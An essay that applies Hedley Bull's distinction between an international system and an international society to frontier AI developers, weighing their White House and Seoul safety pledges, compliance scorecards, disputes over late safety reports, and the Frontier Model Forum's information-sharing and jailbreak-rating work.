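# Do Frontier AI Developers Form a Rule-Bound Society or Only a Competitive System?

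## What separates a society of rivals from a competitive system

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investment. Since 2023, many of them have made public promises about safety. Precautions take time, and a company that takes them while its rivals do not may fall behind. So it matters whether the developers see themselves as bound by common rules or whether each merely adjusts to what the others do.

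Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, two firms watch each other's release dates. When one brings a launch forward by a month, the other cuts its own testing to keep up. Each takes the other's actions into account, but neither has a complaint against the other. In the second, both firms have promised to finish certain tests before any launch, and one launches without finishing them. Its rival may also resent losing customers, but it objects to the broken promise. The offender replies, for example, that the tests were wrong for this model or that it ran an equivalent check instead. Even if the answer is weak, the firm gives it because its managers think they owe the rival one.

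Hedley Bull (1932–1985), an Australian theorist of international relations, drew this distinction for states in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He wanted to explain why states deal with each other in a fairly orderly way under anarchy, by which he meant the absence of a government above them. He belonged to the English School, a tradition that includes Martin Wight and Barry Buzan and studies how states can form a society without a world government. Bull wrote about states, so the application to AI companies below is an interpretation of his ideas.

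### Bull's two definitions

Adam Watson (1987), in *Hedley Bull, states systems and international societies*, thought no part of Bull's contribution to the field was more acute than this distinction, and quoted both definitions. States form a system when they are in regular contact and interact enough to make each one's behaviour "a necessary element in the calculations of the other". That is, neither side can plan sensibly without guessing what the other will do. The definition does not require trust, communication or shared beliefs, so two firms in a price war satisfy it.

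States form a society, and not only a competitive system, when they are "conscious of certain common interests and common values", "conceive themselves to be bound by a common set of rules" in dealing with one another, and "share in the working of common institutions".

The word "conscious" in Bull's definition excludes common interests that nobody has noticed. Two AI companies may both stand to lose from an accident that turns the public against the whole industry, but for Bull this shared interest counts only once they recognise it as common. He was less strict about values, putting "perhaps" before them when he explained the definition.

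The distinction depends mostly on whether members "conceive themselves to be bound" by rules. Two companies can behave identically for years, one from a sense of obligation and the other because the rule happens to suit it, and their conduct during that time won't show which is which. The evidence has to come mainly from how members justify themselves, what they complain about, and what they do when the rule stops suiting them.

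The rules must also govern the members' relations "with one another". A company may follow a strict code out of conviction, or to reassure its customers, without taking on any obligation to its competitors. Finally, sharing in institutions means taking part in running them, not just tolerating them.

In Bull's account, every society requires a system, but a system can exist without a society. Persia and the Greek city-states belonged to one system because neither side could ignore the other, but Persia was not part of the society that the Greek cities formed among themselves. The members of Bull's international society still spy on one another, compete for allies and go to war, so fierce competition between AI companies is not evidence against a society of developers.

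The members of a society also don't need a common purpose. *The English School's approach to international law* (Wilson, 2009) describes how Terry Nardin, a later member of the School, distinguished two kinds of association. In a purposive association, members cooperate toward a shared goal, while in a practical association they pursue different and perhaps incompatible goals but accept common limits on how they pursue them. Nardin considered the society of states a practical association. Developers who disagree about what AI is for, or how dangerous it is, could still form a society of this kind if they agreed on what no competitor may do to win.

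### What a society is for, and the institutions that uphold it

Bull thought any society, whether of people or states, has to secure three elementary goals: some protection against violence, some assurance that members will keep their promises, and some stability in who possesses what. For the society of states, he added the survival of the society itself, the independence of its members, and peace as the normal condition between them.

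Among companies, sabotage and breaking into a rival's networks are close enough to violence for the comparison to hold. Possession covers trade secrets, the numerical weights that make up a trained model and, more doubtfully, a model's outputs, which a competitor can use to train a cheaper imitation (a practice called distillation). Courts and police already handle much of this. They do far less to enforce voluntary promises to test a model before release or to hold it back if it proves dangerous, so a society of developers would have the most to do in getting its members to keep their promises.

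Bull argued that states pursue the elementary goals through five institutions. The balance of power keeps any one state from dictating to the rest. International law states the rules, and diplomacy lets governments communicate and bargain even if they detest each other. In great-power management, the strongest states contain their own quarrels and steer the affairs of the weaker ones. Bull included war as the fifth institution because states fight within some shared conventions and at times use force to defend a right or to stop one power from dominating. Ian Hall, writing for E-International Relations, called the chapters on these institutions "highly derivative" of Wight's earlier work. He thought the book's original contribution was in its first three chapters, on what order is, whether it exists in world politics and how it is maintained.

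Buzan (2004), in *The primary institutions of international society*, calls institutions in Bull's sense "primary institutions". These are durable practices that evolved more than they were designed, and that determine who counts as a member and what members may legitimately do. Buzan notes that Bull explicitly excluded intergovernmental organisations and administrative machinery from his meaning. Organisations and treaty arrangements that states set up deliberately are "secondary institutions". To explain primary institutions, Buzan borrows from the philosopher John Searle. A wall keeps people out because it is solid, while a row of markers does so only if people accept it as a boundary. Paper money also depends on acceptance, and each use of it renews the users' commitment to it.

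Ideas about relations between states can be roughly applied to AI companies. Several developers of similar strength would provide the balance of power, since one far ahead of the rest would have little need for rules. Pledges (public voluntary commitments that no law enforces as such) and shared standards would take the place of international law, and direct channels between rival companies would serve as diplomacy. The richest few developers might take on the great powers' role of managing the system. War is the hardest to match, and its closest equivalent is retaliation within accepted limits, such as cutting a rule-breaker off from information that the others share.

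Two of these are more closely linked than the list suggests. As Wilson explains, Bull thought that respect for international law depends on power, and the will to use it, being spread widely enough that states can defend at least some of their rights when others infringe them. A developer that cannot penalize a rival for breaking a rule can only complain. Having an office, a board and a budget does not make an industry body an institution in Bull's sense, but the body becomes part of one if rivals come to treat what they do through it as normal and expected.

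### Why a broken rule can still be a rule

Bull thought that rules matter among states even though states often break them. A state that attacks a neighbour and offers a pretext, even a dishonest one, concedes that it owes other states an explanation in terms they accept. An attack with no stated reason is a greater danger to the rule, because the attacker no longer concedes that it owes an explanation. Wilson describes the English School's general finding similarly, saying that states sometimes breach the law but rarely do so brazenly, and that they try to offer a plausible legal defence.

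When a company launches without the tests it promised, its explanation can indicate whether it still accepts the rule. A company that says "We did run them" disputes the facts, and one that says "The promise was never meant for minor updates" disputes the rule's scope, but both leave the rule in place. A company that says "We no longer think anyone should make such promises" abandons it. A company can also usually rewrite its own policy the week before it would have broken it, whereas no state can amend a treaty by itself, because changes in international law need the consent of the states they bind. It is hard to call a rule common when each member can revise it alone for its own case.

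Bull thought states conform to rules out of habit, because they value the required conduct anyway, because a stronger power coerces them, or because they want others to reciprocate. Wilson reports that, in Bull's view, international law matters because states so often judge it in their interest to conform, not because they obey it against their interest. A developer that restrains itself for selfish reasons may therefore still be following a rule.

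C. A. W. Manning, who taught international relations at the London School of Economics and influenced the School's thinking on law, put more weight on the audience. He argued that a state acts before "a cloud of witnesses" and often keeps a rule of doubtful benefit because some group whose opinion counts expects it to. When the witnesses stop caring, the state loses that reason to comply. By the 1960s and 1970s Manning thought that reactions to breaches were growing weaker, and Wilson quotes him on the effect: "the less your indignation, the less my self-restraint". Bystanders' reactions to a breach are therefore as informative as the offender's excuse.

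The School's members disagree about what unenforceable declarations achieve, and their disagreement applies directly to pledges. Alan James, who learned from Manning, separated legal rules from other public standards. Members of a society demand that others obey the law, but they only expect compliance with a standard that has no legal force, and they usually feel they have no grounds to insist on it. Pledges are standards of this second kind. James also saw how a vague obligation can come to influence states. They accept it readily, trusting that its looseness will give them an excuse later. Once it has the standing of law, however, others can judge them by it, and since states dislike being accused of breaking the law, they may slowly adjust. He traced the abolition of the slave trade to a legal principle that was vague at first. Robert Jackson, a later member of the School, expected the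 opposite from the broad declarations that politicians sign at the United Nations. The signatories know that nothing obliges them to pursue the ideals they affirm, and when they fail to, the ideals lose value and the public becomes cynical.

Jackson's worry is initially more plausible for AI companies' pledges, because James's argument relied on the status of law, which pledges lack. A pledge could still gain force in the way James described, but only if somebody cites it as grounds for complaint.

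### Five tests for companies

The five tests in the table are this reference's own, because Bull left no checklist. Three of them restate clauses of his definition of a society. The test of answered breaches comes from his account of rule-breaking, and the test of costly restraint is an addition to his work.

| Test | Evidence for a pass | Evidence for a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised common interest | Rivals name a danger or benefit as shared and act on it together | Each company speaks only of its own risks, or brings up the shared danger only to hamper a competitor |
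| Rules owed to one another | Companies accept duties towards rivals, and the rivals rely on them | Promises run only to customers, the public or a government |
| Answered breaches | Rivals object to a breach as a breach, and the accused company gives reasons under the rule | Nobody objects, or the company abandons the rule and sees no need to explain |
| Working joint institutions | Rivals keep using a shared practice or body for difficult business, such as warning one another of dangerous findings | The shared body publishes statements and little else |
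| Restraint kept when it is costly | A company gives up a launch, a contract or a lead because of the rule, while a rival stands to gain | Restraint lasts only while it is free, or ends when a rival profits from ignoring it |

Joint promises to a government are hard to classify under the second row. Suppose five tenants each promise their landlord that they will be quiet after eleven. Each has a duty to the landlord, but whether they also have duties to one another depends on how they respond when one of them plays the drums at midnight. A neighbour who tells the drummer "you agreed to this" is treating the promise as mutual, while one who only calls the landlord is not. Similarly, when several companies sign the same document on the same day, their signatures alone do not establish whether they have duties to one another.

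Of the five tests, the test of answered breaches comes closest to showing whether companies regard themselves as bound by rules. It is also the easiest to misread from outside, because executives may complain to each other in private and a lawyer may advise them against apologizing in writing. Public silence after a breach is evidence that companies fail the test, but weaker evidence than a public dismissal of the breach.

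The test of costly restraint goes beyond Bull's definition of a society, which did not require states to obey rules against their own interests. Members of the School accept that states usually put an urgent national need ahead of the law. A group of developers that failed only this test would therefore still be a society by Bull's definition. The test matters in practice because safety promises are meant for the moment when a rival is about to get ahead, and a society whose rules reliably failed at that moment would do little to reduce the danger. However, a company can present a delay as restraint when it needed the time anyway to finish the product. A delay counts for more if the model was ready, the company said in advance what would make it wait, and a competitor took business from it in the meantime.

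Any of these tests can give a mixed result, because developers might form a society for one purpose and a competitive system for another. For example, they might share warnings about attacks on their networks but have no common rule about when to release a model.

### Objections

Bull's distinction between system and society has critics inside his own tradition. Several earlier writers had faulted his idea of international society but not the distinction. Alan James (1993), in *System or Society?*, challenged the distinction itself, because regular dealings between states already need some rules. Envoys must be able to come and go safely, messages must mean much the same to both sides, and governments that factor one another into their calculations have usually recognized one another as states. Without these conditions, there may be no system left to observe. Buzan has had similar doubts.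 He places international societies along a spectrum from pluralist ones, whose members agree on little more than how to coexist, to solidarist ones, whose members have more in common. This leaves little room for a sharp border between system and society at the pluralist end.

This objection is largely right, and it is stronger for companies than for states. AI developers have always dealt with each other under shared rules. They sign contracts under the same law, publish in the same journals, attend the same conferences and hire each other's staff. If any shared rule made a society, they would have formed one before anybody promised anything about safety, and the finding would be useless. The tests therefore measure how far the companies act as a society on one subject, restraint for the sake of safety. They can do this without a clean border between a system and a society, as long as the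 observer does not count ordinary business conduct as a pass.

A different challenge comes from regime theory, the branch of international relations that studies the arrangements states make on particular issues such as fishing, pollution or trade. Stephen Krasner's standard definition of a regime, which Buzan quotes, covers the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the parties' expectations converge. Regime theorists mostly take the parties and their preferences as given, and explain cooperation as each party's rational pursuit of its own interest. Rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other can keep a bargain for that reason alone, without feeling obliged to. Buzan also notes that regime theory has done more intensive work on economic and technological questions than the English School, has concentrated on recent events, and usually studies a few parties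 negotiating rules on one issue. That focus fits AI developers rather well. The English School has looked mainly at long history, politics and war, and the practices it studies took generations to form, whereas frontier developers have had only a few years. Any joint arrangements they have are therefore far more likely to be secondary institutions, which somebody designed, than primary ones.

Dale Copeland, another critic, questions what causal arguments the English School contributes. According to Wilson, the School's answer is that its writers want a general understanding of the society of states as a whole, which evidence can neither prove nor disprove. That answer is inadequate for AI companies, because whether their restraint will last is a question about causes. Whether to call them a society or a system is worth debating only if the choice affects the answer to that question.

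The society and competitive-system accounts lead to different expectations in some cases. If self-interest explains everything, a company should object to a breach only when the breach hurts it, and should drop its own promise when keeping it no longer helps. If companies also regard the rule as binding, some should object to breaches that do not hurt them, and some should keep the rule when the benefit is uncertain, as Manning thought states often do. Excuses separate the accounts less well than Bull's argument might suggest, because a purely selfish company would also offer them to protect its reputation. Much of the evidence will fit both accounts. Conduct that fits both should not count as evidence of a society, because self-interest is the simpler explanation.

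The remaining objection is that companies, unlike states, have governments above them. The English School puts the absence of a common government first among the features of international society, and holds that almost everything distinctive about international law follows from it. A state can fine an AI developer, search its offices, forbid a sale or take it to court, and competition law may even prohibit some of the agreements that a society of rivals would need. Companies also differ from states at a deeper level. Buzan, taking up a comparison of Manning's, writes that primary institutions define both the pieces in a game and how it is played; sovereignty, for example, is part of what makes something a state. Company law, rather than anything AI developers do together, makes each of them a company.

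Bull's framework can partly meet this objection. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) argues that his concepts could support a wider view of world politics, and that he confined himself to states because he provisionally judged that they most needed study at the time. Buzan writes of "second-order societies", whose members are themselves collective actors, and a company is a collective actor just as a state is. He expects such societies to have few primary institutions, because they are simpler than human societies and have far fewer members. People have also long formed societies with their own rules under a government, such as guilds and professions. The objection does establish that a society of developers would be thinner than a society of states and would owe part of its order to somebody else.

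Government involvement also changes what counts as evidence. A developer that holds back a model may be obeying an order or trying to prevent one, and its explanation after a breach may be meant for a regulator rather than its rivals. Restraint is evidence about relations between the companies only where it goes beyond what a government required, or where no government had asked for it. Governments do not always push for caution. If officials press one developer to drop a safeguard, and a competitor turns down the business on the same terms, neither fear of the state nor the prospect of a sale easily explains the competitor's refusal.

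## The White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul pledges of 2024

Frontier developers made their first two sets of joint safety promises at the invitation of governments. Because they made these promises to governments, they may or may not have taken on duties to one another.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI is not among these sixteen companies.

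The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to work toward sharing information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, to report publicly what each significant new model can and cannot do, to study harms such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

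These commitments took effect at once, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The preamble describes duties to the public, such as making sure that products are safe before people can use them. Only two of the eight commitments involve competitors. In one, companies agreed to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards, which could also pass on warnings. In the other, they agreed to work with industry peers on a technical way of labelling AI-generated material.

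The second set of pledges is more specific. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The signatories included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, while those of the White House pledges had been almost entirely American.

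Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do on reaching them. The strongest promise in either document was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". The companies could also change their approach if they publicly explained the change and their reasons.

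Neither document has a procedure for judging breaches or a penalty for them. Under the Seoul text's heading on accountability, the companies promise only to assign roles and review their own governance. Britain already had reason to doubt that this was enough. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

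### How the White House signatories scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, drawn from their original wording, and scores all sixteen companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the item described. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

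The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but half of them make no models that produce either, and many of those points came automatically. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%, which was higher than for any other commitment. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their company scores, since eleven of the sixteen companies got nothing and the best three got two of the three available points. Companies did second worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

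The individual items are more informative than the averages. Every company published something about what its models can do, which the market rewards anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the US government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. So companies scored well on some promises they had commercial reasons to keep, as Bull would have expected of states. But self-interest doesn't explain the whole pattern, because a company gains from advertising a reward for people who find its bugs, yet half of the sixteen offered no evidence of keeping that commitment.

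### Who met the Seoul deadline

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The other eight were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung could offer some defence, since METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records that IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to honour the commitment.

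Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tried to collect every public version of these frameworks and again found that twelve developers had published one. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The Seoul text has no provision for removing a company, so both remain signatories in good standing, alongside the companies that complied.

Some companies published frameworks that did not contain everything they had promised. In METR's comparison, only six frameworks include conditions for halting both deployment and development: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's, Naver's and xAI's include conditions for halting deployment only, Magic's and Nvidia's for halting development only, and Cohere's includes neither. On a strict reading, then, six of twenty companies had put the central promise of Seoul into their own policies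 by the end of 2025.

Even those policies leave companies a lot of discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The companies did not promise in Seoul to meet those industries' standards, so a low score is not a breach. The more damaging finding is that most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to serious steps such as pausing development. This wording often leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

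Zhu tested whether companies explained changes to their frameworks, a duty closer to the Seoul text. The study traced 710 individual commitments across successive versions of the frameworks and checked whether companies disclosed each material change in their own accounts of the revisions. For 64% of the changes, companies did not say what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, they did not mention even the general subject. Changes that weakened a commitment went unannounced more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%).

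An AI model did the first round of Zhu's coding, and no second person coded the material independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Under the Seoul pledges, companies also committed only to public updates with reasons. A blog post that explains a revision in general terms arguably meets that commitment, but publishing no explanation does not. xAI had issued five versions of its framework and explained none of the four revisions.

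The newest broad scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The index covers far more than compliance with pledges, since the Seoul commitments are one of its 37 indicators and a company also gets credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire.

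The scores allow a rough comparison of signatories with non-signatories. Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul pledges, yet it scored 0.87, almost the same as Z.ai (0.88) and higher than xAI and Mistral, all of which signed. Nine companies are too few to prove much, but the signature alone is a poor guide to how a company behaves.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one later that month.

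Researchers outside the company complained that the first card was late and had little detail. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

Google could argue that it breached neither pledge, because neither sets a deadline for reporting. The White House text requires a report for "all new significant model public releases", and the Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on their models. Google's argument is weak given the purpose of the pledges, because anybody worried about a dangerous model wants the safety evidence before the public gets the model, and calling a release "experimental" does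 not protect the people exposed to it. Still, Google disputed only the rule's scope and said that it had done the testing, so neither answer challenged the rule itself.

No rival company objected in public. OpenAI was in a weak position to object because it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. When two competitors both rely on a narrow reading of the same promise, neither has much reason to hold the other to a broader one.

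### xAI and the missing framework

xAI published a framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Seoul deadline fell, but labelled it a draft. It applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing, and in it xAI promised a revised version within three months. That second deadline, 10 May, passed without a new version. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' policies, pointed this out, and TechCrunch reported it on 13 May. xAI gave no public explanation. The finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, more than three months late.

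xAI plainly missed the deadline it had set for itself. Whether it also missed the Seoul deadline depends on whether a draft about hypothetical models counts as a safety framework. The pledge was meant to show how a company handles the risks of the models it builds, and the draft could not do that because it exempted all of xAI's current models. The finished version was better but still incomplete. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with numerical thresholds but found that the framework did not specify what would follow if a model crossed one. Companies that made the Seoul pledge agreed to specify this.

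No rival company complained about the missed deadline either, but a few weeks later employees of two rivals objected to xAI's conduct. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, and called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless and said it broke with what other major developers did, though he conceded that their practices had problems too. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, posted that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August.

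This exchange looks more like a society than anything else in these two episodes. Marks judged xAI by a practice its competitors shared, and Barak anticipated the suspicion that he was only trying to hurt a rival. Hendrycks disputed the facts but did not deny that xAI should test its models. But Barak and Marks were not writing on behalf of their employers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic took up the complaint as a company. The norm seems to have been stronger among safety researchers, who move between these firms and read each other's work, than among the firms.

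### To whom the promises run

The companies that signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges made similar promises to governments and the public, but did not contract with each other. If Google had a contract with OpenAI to publish safety reports and stopped publishing them, OpenAI could demand a report. It might also have the right to inspect Google's tests, or to withhold its own reports until Google resumed. Neither pledge gives signatories such rights or requires a company to warn the others before it departs from its promises.

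The Seoul pledges would be hard to turn into mutual duties even if the companies wanted to, because each signatory defines what risk is intolerable for its own models. A company that sets a high threshold can release a model that a stricter competitor would hold back, without either breaking its pledge. Each company can also rewrite its policy on its own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies this weakness in voluntary commitments generally, along with the pressure on every company to follow when one lowers its standards.

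The companies accepted identical wording on the same day, knowing who else was accepting it, and some may have signed only because their competitors did. A promise made on that understanding creates expectations among the signatories, even if the text doesn't state them. But a company that felt entitled to its rivals' compliance would presumably have complained when eight of the twenty signatories failed to produce the document they had all agreed to write. The complaints about unmet Seoul promises came from researchers, campaigners, journalists and legislators, the audience for those promises.

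### What outside scoring cannot see

Most of this evidence comes from people reading what companies choose to publish, and they can overestimate or underestimate compliance. A zero from Wang and colleagues means they found no adequate public document. The company may have kept its promise without writing about it, which is especially likely for the security of model weights, where a detailed description would help a thief. Except for public reporting, the White House signatories had not promised to publish evidence of compliance. The 17% for weight security therefore measures disclosure, and actual security could be much better.

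Scores can also be too generous. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it relies partly on companies' own survey answers to judge whether a framework is in operation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something contrary. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse harder to detect.

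Two other gaps in the scores matter more for whether the developers form a society. First, the scores do not separate what companies did because of a pledge from what they would have done anyway. Anthropic might have tested its models just as thoroughly without the White House pledge. Second, the scores do not cover private complaints between rivals, so the companies may have been less silent in 2025 than they appear.

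### The pledges and the five tests

The pledges are reasonably good evidence that the developers recognise a common interest. Competing companies acknowledged a list of dangers, including weapons development and cyberattacks, and agreed that companies should share information about them. But governments convened the companies, so the pledges are weaker evidence of a shared conviction than a text the companies had drawn up unprompted would be.

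The pledges nearly fail the test of whether developers have rules they owe to one another. The exception is information sharing, which only makes sense as something rivals do for each other, but the companies' record on it is uneven. Wang and colleagues scored every company as belonging to an information-sharing body, because all had joined a consortium that the US government set up. Only seven of the sixteen could point to a body that shares information about risks, and most of those did so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that a few large developers founded in 2023. Neither set of pledges created a joint institution, so the Forum is the better case for examining whether developers have one.

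The evidence on whether companies answer for breaches is mixed. Google replied to its critics by referring to the rule, while xAI missed its own deadline without comment. Rival companies said nothing publicly in either case. Their silence is stronger evidence against a society than the breaches are, because Bull expected members of a society to break rules but also expected other members to mind.

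Neither episode required much sacrifice. Finishing a model card or a framework takes some staff time and perhaps a short delay, which is trivial next to abandoning a model. Two of the best-funded companies in the world were late even with this paperwork, which is reason to doubt the promise to halt. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

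## The Frontier Model Forum and direct dealings between rivals

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, the same month they made their White House pledge to establish or join a safety forum. According to the Forum's *Publications*, Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement. The timing suggests that governments pushed the companies both times. But the companies have run the Forum themselves ever since, so it is better evidence than the pledges of whether they share working institutions.

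### Members, money and powers

The Forum is a non-profit with three mandates: to identify good safety practice and support standards, to advance safety research, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives, and it does not lobby. In its launch announcement, *Our purpose*, the Forum also promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but its current account of its governance does not mention one.

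The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is very little for six companies of this size. Four of the six board members work in policy or global affairs. Like ambassadors, they can negotiate for their companies but presumably cannot stop a launch.

The four founders and several philanthropists set up a separate $12 million fund that pays for outside safety research. One of its grants supported a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. Developers, regulators and academics can use the test.

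xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers are absent. The Forum's definition of a frontier model is fairly generous, because a model qualifies if it beats everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The other conditions, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, concern conduct. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, support outside research, and commit to taking part and paying for at least three years. It must also show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". xAI could probably meet the technical condition, but its late safety framework and the missing report on Grok 4 would have made the others harder to meet in 2025.

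Applicants must meet these conditions to join, but the Forum's published terms do not provide for checking them again later, or mention any power to inspect, rank, fine or expel members. By contrast, the institute that American nuclear operators founded inspects and rates its members' plants.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a common way to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. This is the closest the Forum comes to a rating system, and it rates attacks rather than companies. A jailbreak scores higher if it unlocks more dangerous abilities, unlocks a wider range of them, or is easier to find and use. Executives from five of the six members, all but Meta, endorsed the scheme in the announcement. The framework should help companies decide what to fix first, and rivals who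 use the same scale can agree on how serious a jailbreak is, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix one.

### How the information-sharing agreement works

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the companies' experts and lawyers had spent a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections. Before that, the Forum had arranged advance warnings on a smaller scale. For example, it helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

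Suppose a researcher at one member company discovers something worrying. The agreement applies only if the discovery fits one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
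- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement is voluntary, so the company then decides whether to share the discovery. If it does, the information goes only to other members, through a confidential channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the only nine purposes for which recipients may use it, all tied to safety or security. They include detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents. If a rival warns that a new model is unusually good at hacking, a company may use the warning to prepare its own tests, but not to plan a competing product.

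The narrow scope is partly a response to antitrust law, since competitors who tell each other about unreleased products can appear to be colluding. Companies also worry about giving away trade secrets. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. In June 2026 its executive director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

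The limits on using shared information are the clearest example so far of an obligation developers have to one another. The White House and Seoul pledges protected the public, whereas these limits mainly protect the company that shares information, which could hardly speak freely if its rivals ignored them. The Forum's members therefore meet the test of mutual rules better than the pledges' signatories do.

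But the duty begins only once a member has shared something. A company that discovers its new model can help design a pathogen may hide this from every other member without breaking the agreement. Like the protection that states give to envoys and their letters, the rule makes honest communication safer but does not determine what anyone has to say or do.

### What the members have shared

The Forum has published two accounts of the agreement's first year. In February 2026, it reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or hacking that could serve harmless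 or harmful purposes. In its May brief, the Forum called the first year's results promising and said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

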